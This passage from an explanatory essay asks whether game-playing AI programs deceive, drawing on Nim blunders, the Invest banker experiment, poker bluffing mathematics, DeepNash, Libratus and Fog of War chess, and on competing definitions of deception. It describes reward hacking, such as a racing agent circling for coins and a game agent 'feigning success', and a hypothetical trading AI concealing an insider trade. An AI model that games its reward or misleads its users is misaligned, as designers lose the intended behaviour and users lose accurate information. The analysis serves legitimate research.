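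The five-heap program had such gaps. In the starting position, its policy network gave the winning move a probability of 97.9%. In the position 1, 3, 5, 5, 9, it gave 97.4% to taking 8 counters from the last heap, one too many. That leaves 1, 3, 5, 5, 1, and the opponent wins by taking the whole heap of 3. The value network rated the resulting position as almost certainly lost, which should have steered the search towards other moves. But the search, of the same kind that explored Move 37, spent only 0.00021% of its more than 4 million simulations on the winning move, or about nine.

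Zhou and Riis blame the odd-or-even counting that the nim-sum requires, which is hard for neural networks to learn. A chessboard with one corner covered still gives a fair idea of who is winning, but a Nim position with one heap covered may give no idea at all. A network that judges positions by their resemblance to earlier ones therefore gets little useful information from the comparison, and it trains on the results of games that it played badly.

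Two further experiments support this. When Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with a table with a separate entry for each five-heap position, the program picked the right move about twice as often. They also changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from certain heaps. Under these rules, the best strategy is simply to take one counter at a time, and the original network learned it within ten rounds of training.

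They leave open the possibility that an AlphaZero-style program could master Nim. Their network was small, and they didn't try every setting or test several newer variants. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM* describes a follow-up by Riis in which a network that is also given the previous position can learn a rule for restoring the balance. Chomp is in the same family of games, where both players have the same moves available, so AlphaZero's blunders on the larger chocolate bars may have a similar cause.

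Zhou and Riis also studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. They composed an endgame that works like a small game of Nim. Leela's policy network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4% and the winning move 20.7%, but its value network rated the winning move higher, and the search corrected the choice after examining three positions. Search usually corrects the networks' mistakes in this way, but it failed in a position from a real game between Leela and Stockfish. Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves after examining more than a million positions. A conventional engine would normally find such a checkmate almost instantly.

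The Nim results, like the blunders in Chomp, are a reason not to assume that a strong program's strange move is sound when the position is unlike those it usually plays, however high the program's confidence.

### Games that mislead the program

An opponent trained to look for weaknesses can force errors like these during play, as happened to KataGo, but a designer can also build a game that causes them. *Deceptive Games* (Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) presents a set of small arcade games whose rewards lead a program away from the best strategy. "Deception" here means misleading the program through these rewards, without lying to it about the rules or the state of the game. In a footnote, Anderson and colleagues attribute any intention to the designer. A program with unlimited computing power would be immune because it could check every possible sequence of actions, but real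 programs have to take shortcuts, and each game exploits one of them.

Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, tested a standard learning algorithm of the time on four of these games. In one of them, Invest, the player collects a few coins and can then hand them to three bankers. A banker takes the coins, disappears, and comes back later with more:

| Banker | Takes | Returns | Delay |
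|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 points | 5 points | 30 time steps |
| Red | 7 points | 15 points | 60 time steps |
| Blue | 5 points | 10 points | 90 time steps |

The best strategy is to invest with all three bankers as often as possible. At the start of training, the program moved at random, bumped into the bankers, and scored fairly well. Then it learned that it lost points when it touched a banker. It first stopped visiting Blue, then Red, then Green, and its score fell. Eventually it learned that Green was worth visiting.

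In its final strategy, the program invested with Green, ran to a corner on the far right of the map, waited there until Green returned, and then ran back to invest again. Bontrager and colleagues trained the program from scratch five times, and it did this every time, sometimes using the top corner and sometimes the bottom one. Standing next to the banker would have earned more, because the program could have reinvested sooner.

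Reaching that corner gives the program no hidden advantage. The run takes about as long as Green's delay, so the reward tended to arrive just as the program reached the corner. Bontrager and colleagues think the program learned to treat touching the corner as part of what produced the reward. They compare this to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's pigeons, which developed elaborate movements while a machine fed them at regular intervals regardless of what they did.

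Discounting later rewards would explain only part of this. With a discount factor of 0.99, Blue's 10 points after 90 steps would be worth about 4 at the time of investing, less than the 5 invested. But Red's 15 points after 60 steps would be worth about 8.2, more than the 7 invested, and the program ignored Red too. Its main difficulty was working out which of its earlier actions had caused a reward. It still averaged 69.6 points. Of six programs that planned ahead with a model of the game, one averaged 190 and the other five scored below 18.

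### The reward given and the game intended

In Invest, the designers rewarded the high score they wanted, but the program failed to get it. Designers can also reward the wrong thing, and a program can then collect its reward very efficiently while playing terribly, which researchers call reward hacking.

Imagine a racing game that pays 10 points for finishing and 1 point for a coin that reappears every ten moves. A program is about to make a move that will either cross the finishing line or take the coin. Crossing the line is worth 10. If the discount factor is 0.99, turning back and circling for the coin for ever is worth

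1 + 0.99¹⁰ + 0.99²⁰ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 10.5,

so the program should turn back. It would look broken to a spectator, and a rival driver might suspect a trick. By the reward it was given, the program has made the best move.

Dharna and colleagues collected 26 first-hand accounts of AI systems surprising the researchers who worked with them. In one, a program playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game to "feign success", as they put it. Training on reward can produce this behaviour without the intent to deceive that "feign" suggests. If hallucinating brings the reward that was meant for success, training will make hallucinating more likely.

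We can't use these accounts to estimate how often reward hacking happens, because Dharna and colleagues chose them for being surprising. But they mostly left out staged tests of whether a system would misbehave, and concentrated on behaviour that turned up while researchers were working on something else. The researchers are therefore unlikely to have coaxed the programs into it.

The distinction matters in practice because errors and moves aimed at another goal respond differently to training. With enough training, the program in Invest might learn to wait beside the banker, since that earns more points. More training would only make the racing program better at circling for its coin, and its designers would have to change the reward to get it to finish the race.

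## What would make a misleading move a deception?

A rival driver who sees the racing program turn back from the finishing line may suspect a trick. Deep Blue's random rook move may have led Kasparov to overrate the machine, and AlphaGo's style of play led professionals to misread the board. To say which of these, if any, was a deception, we need a definition, which researchers often don't give. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that 39% of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of deception.

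*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) explains that a speaker must assert something false to lie. A chess move or a marching army asserts nothing. The standard philosophical definition of deception is broader, requiring only that someone intentionally causes another agent to form a false belief. This definition is hard to apply to programs because people disagree about whether a program can have intentions or beliefs. Three kinds of definition try to get around this disagreement.

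### A regular pattern of false beliefs

In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues call behaviour deceptive when it regularly leaves others with false beliefs and serves some aim besides accuracy, even if the deceiver has no beliefs or goals of its own. They chose this definition because they worry about fraud and election tampering, which do the same harm whether or not the program intends it. They ask whether we would call the same behaviour deceptive in a human. Their examples include bluffs in poker, feints in a war game, broken promises in the board game Diplomacy, and chatbots that repeat the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.

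Every game program pursues an outcome other than the truth, namely winning, so whether a misleading move is a deception depends on how the false belief must be connected to the win. Park and colleagues describe false beliefs in one version as arising "in the pursuit of" the other outcome, and in another as a "means" to it. AlphaGo gave professionals the impression of an even game while it pursued a win, so it arguably satisfies the first, looser wording. It satisfies the second only if the impression helped it win, for example by discouraging Lee Sedol from taking risks.

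In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) thinks this definition is useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a program acts as it does. He imagines a system that tosses two coins. One decides whether it will trade on inside information, and the other decides whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time it trades and does not admit it, which looks like deceit. But the coins are independent, so the system's failure to admit the trade is not caused by any advantage in hiding it. This would still be true if the coins were weighted to make that combination more common.

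Park and colleagues could reply that a pair of coins doesn't pursue any outcome. The chatbot that repeats the myth about knuckles is a harder case for them. Its training aimed at imitating text rather than at truth, and it regularly misleads people. But it may repeat the myth only because the sentence is common in its training text, in which case it gains nothing from the reader's mistake.

### Belief and intention without an inner life

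Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a stricter definition in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it. An agent S deceives an agent T about a claim if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes the claim, and the claim is false, and
3. S does not believe the claim.

They define belief and intention by behaviour. T believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed the claim is false. Suppose a car slows down at a sign warning of ice, and would have kept its speed if it had detected a dry road. In this sense the car believes the road is icy, whether a person or a computer is driving. If it would have slowed down either way, its behaviour doesn't reveal what it believes about the ice.

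S intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. The test is whether S would be at least as content with the other policy if the outcome were guaranteed. For example, a person who leaves home early, but would be just as happy to leave later if their train were certain to wait, is leaving early to catch the train.

On this approach, an agent is any system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A program that learns from wins and losses qualifies, because further training would make it play a move less often if that move stopped winning.

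### A weak defender that holds its ground

Sahbane and colleagues apply the definition to a small war game. A defender is strong with a probability of 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its own strength and decides whether to defend or retreat. The attacker sees that decision, but not the defender's strength, and then chooses whether to attack. It earns 1 for attacking a weak defender or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The defender earns 2 if the attacker leaves it alone, plus 1 for doing what suits its strength, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. Its total reward is therefore:

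| | Defends, no attack | Defends, attack | Retreats, no attack | Retreats, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defender | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Weak defender | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the attacker attacks only defenders that retreat. A weak defender then earns 1 by retreating and 2 by defending, so it defends, as a strong one does. Seeing a defence doesn't help the attacker tell whether the defender is strong. Nine defenders in ten are strong, so the attacker earns 0.9 on average by leaving them alone and would earn 0.1 by attacking. The two strategies therefore form an equilibrium.

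Now suppose the defender is weak. The attacker holds off, as it would if it had seen a strong defender, but it would have attacked if it had seen a weak one. It therefore falsely believes that the defender is strong.

To find out whether the defender intends to prevent the attack, compare its policy with the honest one of defending when strong and retreating when weak:

| | Attacker attacks those that retreat | Attacker certain never to attack |
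|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 |
| Honest policy | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.0 |

The defender would do better to be honest if peace were guaranteed, so it defends when weak to keep the attacker away. It also doesn't believe that it is strong, because it defends even after observing that it is weak. The defender meets all three conditions, so it deceives the attacker.

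The attacker can know exactly how the defender plays and still fall for this. The defender could announce its policy and lose nothing, because the attacker's best reply would be the same. The attacker is right to be 90% confident, and is mistaken only about the one game in ten in which the defender is weak. Some people would say instead that the attacker made a good bet and lost. That objection matters most for poker, where both players may know how often the other bluffs.

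The weak defender also doesn't create the false belief. An attacker that saw nothing would leave it alone, because most defenders are strong, and the defence only prevents the attacker from finding out that this one is weak. In Sahbane and colleagues' second game, an adviser sees a number that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and reports a number to someone who has to bet on it. The adviser usually gains when the bet is right, but in one game in ten it gains more if the bet is wrong in a particular way. The bettor's best policy is still to follow the advice. When the adviser misreports the number, it does create a false belief, because the bettor had no opinion before. Ward's definition covers both games because it depends on what caused the decision. The weak defender is a doubtful case under the standard philosophical definition, since the attacker already held the false belief.

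Starace and colleagues slightly reword Ward's third condition to apply it to algorithms, requiring that the program would behave differently if the false claim were true. The weak defender fails this test because it would also have defended if it had been strong, so its move would not count as deception. Ward's original wording seems better for games, because the most convincing way to feign strength is to do exactly what a strong player would do.

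AlphaGo's misleadingly even games do not count as deception under Ward's definition if, as Yudkowsky supposed, the program took no account of how Lee Sedol saw the board. In that case, AlphaGo would have had no more reason to choose a different move even if Lee had been certain to think the game was level whatever it played.

### Signals that pay the sender

Biologists describe deception even in animals that few people would say have intentions. A moth that looks like bark deceives birds, whatever happens in its brain. In the theory of animal signalling, a signal is deceptive if the receiver wrongly takes it to indicate some condition and so responds in a way that benefits the sender. The 2025 survey also called *AI Deception* builds its formal definition on this theory. In a game, the signal would be a move. Under the survey's definition, a move is deceptive if the opponent's response benefits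 or could benefit the program, the response is rational given what the opponent believes, and that belief differs from the program's own.

That last requirement oddly compares the opponent's belief with the program's belief instead of with the truth. Suppose a program rates its own attack as unsound but launches it anyway, and the opponent takes the attack seriously and retreats. If the attack was actually sound, the opponent's belief was true, yet the survey's formal definition would still count this as deception. Park's and Ward's definitions would not. The requirement also depends on the program having a belief, although the survey aims to define deception without mental states. Ward's behavioural test could be used to attribute that belief to the program. Elsewhere the survey refers simply to false beliefs, which suits games better.

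The survey is more helpful for telling a deceptive strategy from an error that happens to mislead someone. Its signs of a deceptive strategy are that the signal becomes more likely the more it benefits the sender, recurs in similar situations, and changes the receiver's behaviour by changing the receiver's beliefs. Researchers can check the last sign by interfering with the signal.

Deep Blue's bug was no more likely to occur when it was useful, so even if the rook move did mislead Kasparov, it was a lucky error. The weak defender's behaviour, by contrast, adapts to which move scores higher. If attackers began to attack everyone, it would score 0 by defending and 1 by retreating, so a program that learned from its results would start to retreat.

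### The baboon that stared across the valley

Primatologists had a similar dispute in the 1980s. In one incident, a young male baboon attacked a juvenile, whose screams brought several adults running. The attacker stood up on his hind legs and stared into the distance, as baboons do when they notice a predator or a rival troop. The adults stopped, looked the same way, and never attacked him. The observers searched the valley with binoculars and found nothing.

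*Tactical deception in primates* (Whiten and Byrne, 1988) collects 75 records of tactical deception, many of them from replies to a questionnaire sent to 115 primatologists. In the paper's sense, an animal deceives tactically when it takes an act it normally uses honestly and occasionally uses it in another context, where a familiar companion is likely to misread it, to the deceiver's advantage. The deceptive use has to be uncommon, because companions stop responding to an animal that deceives them too often. The same limit applies in the war game. If more than half of all defenders were weak, the attacker would do better to attack everyone that defends, and pretending to be strong would no longer protect anyone.

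This definition covers only what the act achieves. Whiten and Byrne treated whether the animal represents what the other one sees or believes as a separate question. Bennett (1988), in *Thoughts about Thoughts*, explains that deception seemed a promising place to look for such representations because an animal that wants to produce an error in another's mind must have some representation of that mind. But an observer has to show that the animal wanted the error, and not just the food it obtained as a result.

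Intent to deceive is hard to show. One female baboon groomed a male until he lolled back, then snatched the antelope he had caught. She may have planned the theft, or she may have turned to grooming because she couldn't get the meat and then taken her chance when he relaxed, which Whiten and Byrne call "blind opportunism". A chimpanzee called Figan once walked away from a feeding place, drew the rest of the group after him, and came back alone to eat the bananas. The first time may have been a coincidence, but he did it repeatedly. Critics of such anecdotes argued that ordinary learning explains them just as well, because an animal repeats whatever has brought it food before. A program learns from self-play in roughly the same way.

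Whiten and Byrne looked for behaviour that fitted the other animal's point of view. One female spent 20 minutes shifting about two metres to a place behind a rock, where she groomed a young male, something her group's leader often didn't tolerate. From his resting place the leader could see her back and the top of her head, but not her hands or the young male. A simple rule such as "move until you can't see him" would not have produced that position. A single observation might be a coincidence, but if an animal adjusts to what another can see in many different arrangements, the simplest explanation is that it represents the other's view. Otherwise it would need a separate learned rule for each arrangement.

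Whiten and Byrne thought most of their records clearly showed deceit, but in most cases they could not tell whether the animal represented the other's mind. *Cognitive Evolution in Primates* quantitatively compares an extensive catalogue of such records and associates those that imply a grasp of others' mental states with the great apes, especially chimpanzees. In *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, Heyes (1998) reserves the phrase "theory of mind" for animals that have concepts such as "believe" and "know", which requires more than tracking where a companion is looking. Researchers could argue for years about what the baboon understood because the answer didn't affect the plainer finding that he had misled his pursuers and escaped.

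### How much should the word require?

The best argument for using "deception" broadly is that the opponent is affected in the same way whatever goes on inside the program. In the war game, the attacker spares a weak defender and loses a point, whether a general or a neural network controls the defence. A program that learns from its results keeps defending when weak because attackers hold off, so the attacker's mistake is not an accident. We can therefore predict that the program will mislead attackers when this improves its results and stop when it doesn't. It makes sense to have a word for this behaviour even before philosophers agree about machine minds.

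Park and colleagues point out that functionalists, who identify a mental state by the role it plays in a system, could say that a program literally has beliefs and goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes a related position, that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as having one. On this view, an explicit internal representation might be sufficient for having a belief, but it would not be necessary.

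However, the smallest program that plays the war game correctly has just two lines, "if strong, defend" and "if weak, defend". Neither line mentions an attacker or what the attacker believes. Training may have produced these lines because defending deters attackers, but the finished program contains only the moves that score well. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming by AI systems with earlier attempts to teach apes language, says that a deceiver must also privately keep an accurate representation of the truth. The two-line program receives its true strength as an input, but its move is the same either way.

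Representing the opponent's beliefs would also make a practical difference. Suppose the attacker can see how strong the defender is. A weak defender should then retreat, since defending no longer fools the attacker and earns 0 instead of 1. The two-line program defends anyway. A program that represents the attacker's beliefs could work out that the pretence is useless, even if it had never encountered this situation in training. If a program retreats in many new situations of this kind, that is evidence that it represents the attacker's beliefs, by the same reasoning that Whiten and Byrne applied to the baboon behind the rock.

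Shkolnikov's test is less demanding. He checks whether the program's preference for false answers depends on what it gains by misleading someone. In his trading example, the program can answer falsely by denying a trade it made, which protects its profit, or by confessing to a trade it didn't make, which gains it nothing. If it favours only the profitable falsehood, the advantage of misleading the user probably contributes to its choice. He adds that this wouldn't show where the strategy came from. A person who reads out a misleading script may deceive the listener even though someone else devised the deception.

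For games, the wide use of "deception" seems better, provided that the misleading effect helps to explain why the program makes the move. Under the narrow use, we could not call even an obvious pretence deceptive until someone had examined the program's internals. Whether the program represents the opponent's belief is worth finding out, but it is a separate question about how the program deceives.

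### Four conditions to check

The definitions combine four conditions:

- **False belief.** The opponent acts as though something false were true, for example about a hidden piece or the program's next move.
- **Benefit through the belief.** The program does better because the opponent has this belief, and would lose the advantage if the opponent knew the truth.
- **Selection for the effect.** The program makes the move because it misleads, either because it calculated this effect or because training favoured the move on account of it.
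- **Representation of the belief.** Something inside the program stands for what the opponent believes, and the program uses it to choose its move.

| | False belief | Benefit through it | Selection for the effect | Representation of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Required | Required on the stricter wording | A regular pattern is enough | Not required |
| Ward and colleagues | Required, and the deceiver must not share it | Required, through the opponent's decision | Required, as intention | Not required |
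| The 2025 survey | The belief must differ from the sender's | Required, but a potential benefit is enough | Used to tell strategy from error | Not required |
| Whiten and Byrne | A likely misreading is enough | Required | Not required | A separate question |
| The narrow use | Required | Required | Required | Required |

Neither Deep Blue's rook move nor AlphaGo's even-looking games seem to have been selected for their misleading effect. The weak defender meets every condition except representing the opponent's belief, which a program doesn't need to do in so simple a game. DeepNash, the Stratego program that chased an enemy piece with a low-ranking Scout, clearly gained from its opponent's false belief about the Scout. But the chase alone doesn't show whether training had favoured such moves because they mislead, or whether anything in the network represented what the opponent believed.

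## Is a bluff a deception or a calculated random choice?

DeepNash's chase with the Scout was a bluff, an action that makes a player's hidden pieces or cards look stronger or weaker than they are. To judge it properly, we would need to know how often DeepNash chases the same way with a real 10, and how often it should. Stratego is far too large for anyone to calculate the ideal frequency, but one version of poker is small enough to solve on paper.

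### A bluff one time in three

Harold Kuhn developed this game in 1950. It uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip into the pot and take a card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player can bet one more chip or check, which means passing without a bet. After a check, the second player has the same choice. A player who faces a bet can call it by adding a chip, or fold and give up the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

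The game has a family of equilibria, which *AlphaExploitem* (2026) sets out in full. In the simplest one, the first player always checks. The second player then always bets with the king, always checks with the queen, and bets with the jack one time in three. The jack can't win if the players compare cards, so betting with it is a bluff.

Suppose the first player has the queen and faces a bet. The second player was equally likely to hold the king or the jack. For every three kings that bet, there is one jack that bets, so the chance of a bluff is one in four. The pot now holds three chips and calling costs one. Compared with folding, calling therefore gains on average

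¼ × 3 − ¾ × 1 = 0.

The first player does equally well by calling or folding. To see why the second player should aim for this, let b be the probability of betting with the jack. The table gives the second player's average result for each deal, depending on what the first player does with the queen. (The first player always folds a jack to a bet and always calls with a king.)

| First player's card | Second player's card | Queen folds to a bet | Queen calls a bet |
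|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | 1 | 1 |
| Jack | King | 1 | 1 |
| Queen | Jack | 2b − 1 | −1 − b |
| Queen | King | 1 | 2 |
| King | Jack | −1 − b | −1 − b |
| King | Queen | −1 | −1 |
| **Average** | | **b/6** | **(1 − 2b)/6** |

The first player can choose the column that is worse for the second, so the second player is guaranteed only the smaller average. This guaranteed average is largest when b = 1 − 2b, so b is one third and the second player wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. A second player who never bluffs averages 0, because the first player can safely fold the queen to every bet, and the second player then never wins an extra chip by betting the king. A second player who always bluffs with the jack loses an average of 1/6 of a chip per hand, because the first player will always call with the queen.

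The bluff earns nothing extra in the hands where the second player makes it. Checking with the jack loses one chip. In equilibrium the first player calls with the queen one time in three, so betting with the jack averages

½ × (⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 2) + ½ × (−2) = −1,

where the first half covers a queen and the second a king. The profit comes in other hands, when the second player has the king and a queen calls.

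Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave two motives for bluffing: to seem strong when weak and to seem weak when strong. Betting with the jack serves both, because it may win the pot at once and it makes a bet with the king look like a possible bluff. The first player also hides strength in this equilibrium by checking with the king, which poker players call slow-playing, and wins an extra chip whenever the opponent bluffs with the jack. According to *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026), bluffing and slow-playing also occur at equilibrium in a three-player version with a fourth card, the ace.

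### What the caller gets wrong

When the first player folds the queen to a jack, they lose one chip with the better card, and calling would have won them two. But, like the attacker in the previous section's war game, the first player estimated the odds correctly and would have gained nothing from knowing the second player's exact policy.

Ahmadi and colleagues therefore don't count this as deception. They treat randomising as unpredictability, which is "not deceptive in and of itself", and call play non-deceptive if it follows a fixed, publicly known mixture. They acknowledge that earlier work used bluffing in Kuhn's game as a model of deception. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021), for example, finds "some elements of deceptive behavior" in the same equilibrium.

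Ahmadi and colleagues' definition suits the games they study, where a player can be wrong only about what the other will do. Showing heads in matching pennies doesn't represent anything, whereas a bet in Kuhn's game is evidence about a hidden card. Before the second player acts, a first player with the queen thinks there is a one-half chance that the second player has the jack. A check would reveal the jack, because the king always bets. A bet lowers the chance to one quarter. So when the second player has the jack, the bet moves even a perfectly rational opponent's estimate away from the truth. Over many hands the estimates are right on average, because the same bet moves them towards the truth when the second player has the king.

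Bluffing also doesn't require randomising. The weak defender in the war game defended every time. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* notes that small poker endgames have near-optimal strategies without random choices. The deal can supply the uncertainty in these games. A player with many possible weak hands can always bluff with the weakest third of them, instead of bluffing with one weak hand in three at random.

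It is harder to say whether the player who folds the queen has a false belief. Under Ward's behavioural test, a player who folds acts as though they had seen a king, and one who calls acts as though they had seen a jack. But the same player, with the same estimate, folds or calls depending on a random draw, and it would be odd to say the draw changed the player's belief about the card. Someone who thinks a well-founded estimate of 75% can't be a false belief will agree with Ahmadi and colleagues that nobody was deceived.

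Still, the bluff works only because the opponent can't see the card. If the cards were face up, betting with the jack would always lose two chips instead of one. It seems reasonable to say that an equilibrium bluff deceives the opponent about the card but not about the policy.

In *Learning to Bluff*, Hurwitz and Marwala (2007) contrasted the view that bluffing is purely psychological with the view that it is playing the odds. They favoured the second, and trained small neural networks to play Lerpa, a card game in which players first decide whether to play their hand or fold. The programs learned to predict how many chips each choice would bring. In one hand, a program with a low trump and two other low cards stayed in, while another with a much better hand folded. When Hurwitz and Marwala had the programs replay the same deal, the one with the weak hand eventually folded, and the one with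 the better hand then immediately started to play.

So a player with a better hand did fold against the weak one, but did so because a third player was winning every time, so the supposed bluff was losing chips. The program may simply have overrated its cards. To show that a program bluffs because bluffing wins more chips, researchers need to compare what it wins by bluffing with what it would win otherwise, as we can in Kuhn's game.

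### Ten thousand dollars into a small pot

In 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players can bet all their chips at any time. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, Brown recalls that humans chose their bets in proportion to the pot. With $100 in the pot, they might bet between $25 and $100, or $150 if they felt adventurous, but Libratus would sometimes bet around $10,000. A professional with the second-best possible hand might then sit for five minutes, wondering whether the program had the best hand or was bluffing.

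The reasoning from Kuhn's game shows how such an "overbet" can make sense. Suppose that nobody can bet again, and that the caller's hand beats every bluff and loses to every strong hand. With a pot of P and a bet of s, calling risks s to win P + s. It breaks even when bluffs make up

s / (P + 2s)

of the bets, which is one quarter for Kuhn's pot of 2 and bet of 1. The bluffer risks s to win P, and breaks even when the opponent calls P / (P + s) of the time. For a pot of $100, this gives:

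| Bet | Share of bluffs at which calling breaks even | Share of calls at which bluffing breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 25% | 67% |
| $100 | 33% | 50% |
| $150 | 37.5% | 40% |
| $10,000 | 49.8% | 1% |

Nearly half of the $10,000 bets can be bluffs before calling becomes profitable. A professional who calls one with the second-best hand therefore has close to an even chance of winning or losing $10,000. Real hands are more complicated, since there are usually more cards and bets to come, but the example shows why Brown emphasises having "the right balance of hands". Bad players also bet everything for no reason, he says, so the best players associated overbets with bad play and ignored them for a long time, though they use them much more now.

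Brown took his opponents' struggles as a sign that Libratus was playing well. At equilibrium, a good bet often makes calling and folding equally good for the opponent, as it does for the player with the queen. But people also struggle with unfamiliar situations, so the long pauses don't prove that Libratus had the balance right.

Brown's account also contains better evidence. At the end of each day, his team gave the professionals a log of every hand Libratus had held, including those it wouldn't normally have had to show. The professionals could check how often its huge bets had been bluffs, and they still lost. The logs may have contained too few of these bets to estimate the rate precisely. Even so, Libratus's success probably didn't depend on the professionals misjudging how often it bluffed, although they still had to guess whether it was bluffing in any one hand.

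A program that looks for an equilibrium would make the same overbets against an opponent with no habits or expectations. The overbets therefore don't establish Dharna and colleagues' conclusion that a strong enough program will exploit patterns in human expectations as readily as patterns in the game. The professionals may have been surprised only because they had neglected a good move.

Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, also used overbets and beat professionals at six-player hold'em. With more than two players, equilibrium play offers less protection, because a player can lose chips to one opponent through another's mistake. Pluribus's results show that bluffing still works in practice without the guarantee a player has in Kuhn's game.

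### Bluffs in Stratego

DeepNash's researchers call the Scout's chase a positive bluff, because it made a weak piece look strong. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* also describes a negative bluff. DeepNash moved its unidentified 10, and the opponent took it for a weaker piece, attacked it with an 8, and lost the 8. In a third game, DeepNash brought an unidentified Scout close to the opponent's 10, as a player might do with a Spy. The move helped it capture a 5 with a 7 a few moves later.

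The researchers say they use words such as "deception" and "bluffing" for convenience, to describe the moves as a human observer naturally might. DeepNash doesn't search ahead or explicitly calculate what its opponent is likely to hold. Self-play training shifted its policy towards an equilibrium, and the bluffs developed during that training.

But DeepNash did learn the value of keeping its pieces hidden. Its network receives a record of what each side could have worked out about the other's pieces. In one game it had lost a 7 and an 8, but it had identified the opponent's 10, 9 and several other strong pieces, while the opponent had identified none of its remaining pieces. Its value function still gave it about a 70% chance of winning, and it did win. In another game, it could have captured a 6 with its 9 but didn't consider the move, probably because the capture would have revealed the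 9. Judged by piece count alone, passing up the capture would look like a mistake. Whether or not we call this deception, DeepNash chose moves partly because they kept information from the opponent.

However, three selected games don't show how often DeepNash bluffs. If it chased 8s much more often with Scouts than with 10s, a well-informed opponent would stop believing the chase, and the successful bluff would be a weakness that nobody had yet exploited. Sokota and colleagues point out that DeepNash's opponents on the Gravon website were far from the top human level. The opponents also didn't know that they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for such habits. DeepNash won 42 of its 50 games there. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship it won 19 and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it.

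The same problem affects one of Park and colleagues' examples of deception, a feint by AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. The claim comes from a 2019 report on AlphaStar. An account of a match can show that the opponent's army ended up in the wrong place, but not whether AlphaStar would have sent the same units if the opponent had been unable to see them. The feint might therefore have been a real attack that AlphaStar abandoned when a better one became available.

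Sokota and colleagues gave their own Stratego program, Ataraxos, a harder test. It played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history. The researchers told him that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play, paid him $100 for each win, and gave him time to prepare between games. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer had a good opportunity to find out whether its bluffs relied on him misjudging its habits, although 20 games may be too few to expose a rare bluff.

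Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos searches before it moves. A second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces from the play so far. Ataraxos then tries out its possible moves against these predictions, playing both sides for up to 40 half-moves and comparing the resulting positions. The simulated opponent plays as the program learned to in self-play, where neither side could see the other's hidden pieces. A bluff can therefore score well in the search, since an opponent without that information would back away from it.

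This can lead the search to exploit the simulated opponent. Sokota and colleagues prevent that by penalising moves that stray too far from the policy that Ataraxos learned in training. When they removed the penalty, the program's Elo rating fell from 2218 to 1733, below the 2095 it achieved without any search. They explain that the search had adapted to quirks of its own network that other opponents don't share. A bluff at equilibrium doesn't have this weakness, since it doesn't rely on a particular opponent's quirks.

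Players told Sokota and colleagues that Ataraxos uses some bluffs less often than humans do but makes others that humans consider "altogether too risky to play". They also found its pieces hard to identify from their movement, and it seemed uncannily lucky to them, as if it always had the right piece in the right place. These are impressions rather than counts, but a player who moves strong and weak pieces in much the same way might well seem lucky, because the opponent can't tell in advance which attacks are bluffs.

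### Bluffing, hiding and guessing in Fog of War chess

In Fog of War chess, players can see only the squares that their own pieces can move to. The game itself has no random elements. If a player always made the same move in the same situation, an opponent who knew this could work out where every piece was and would in effect be playing ordinary chess against someone who can't see the board. Good players therefore have to randomise their moves.

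Obscuro, a program by Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm, beat the top-ranked human by 16 games to 4. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* states that "Obscuro bluffs" and gives an example from a game the program played against itself. White captured on d6 with a bishop, although it knew that Black was defending that square. Black could not see White's queen, and if it had been on d1, protecting the bishop, Black would have risked losing its own queen by recapturing. White's queen was elsewhere, so the capture worked only because Black had to allow for a defence that didn't exist.

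Other strange moves by Obscuro depend on hidden information without being bluffs. In one game against the top-ranked player, Obscuro was losing and sent its queen on a long detour to hunt the enemy king, leaving its own king undefended. If Black had known the plan, he could easily have stopped it or counterattacked. Obscuro didn't disguise what the queen was doing, but Black couldn't see its moves and lost his king.

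In another position, White was slightly behind and gave up a rook to draw out Black's king. White could then attack the king with its bishop from either of two squares, and chose between them at random. Black could not tell which square the bishop was on, so White had a 50% chance of winning immediately. If the attack failed, White would be down material worth about three pawns. The sacrifice is a clear example of a calculated random choice, even though it looks like a blunder. White's chances would have been the same if it had announced in advance that it would choose by tossing a coin.

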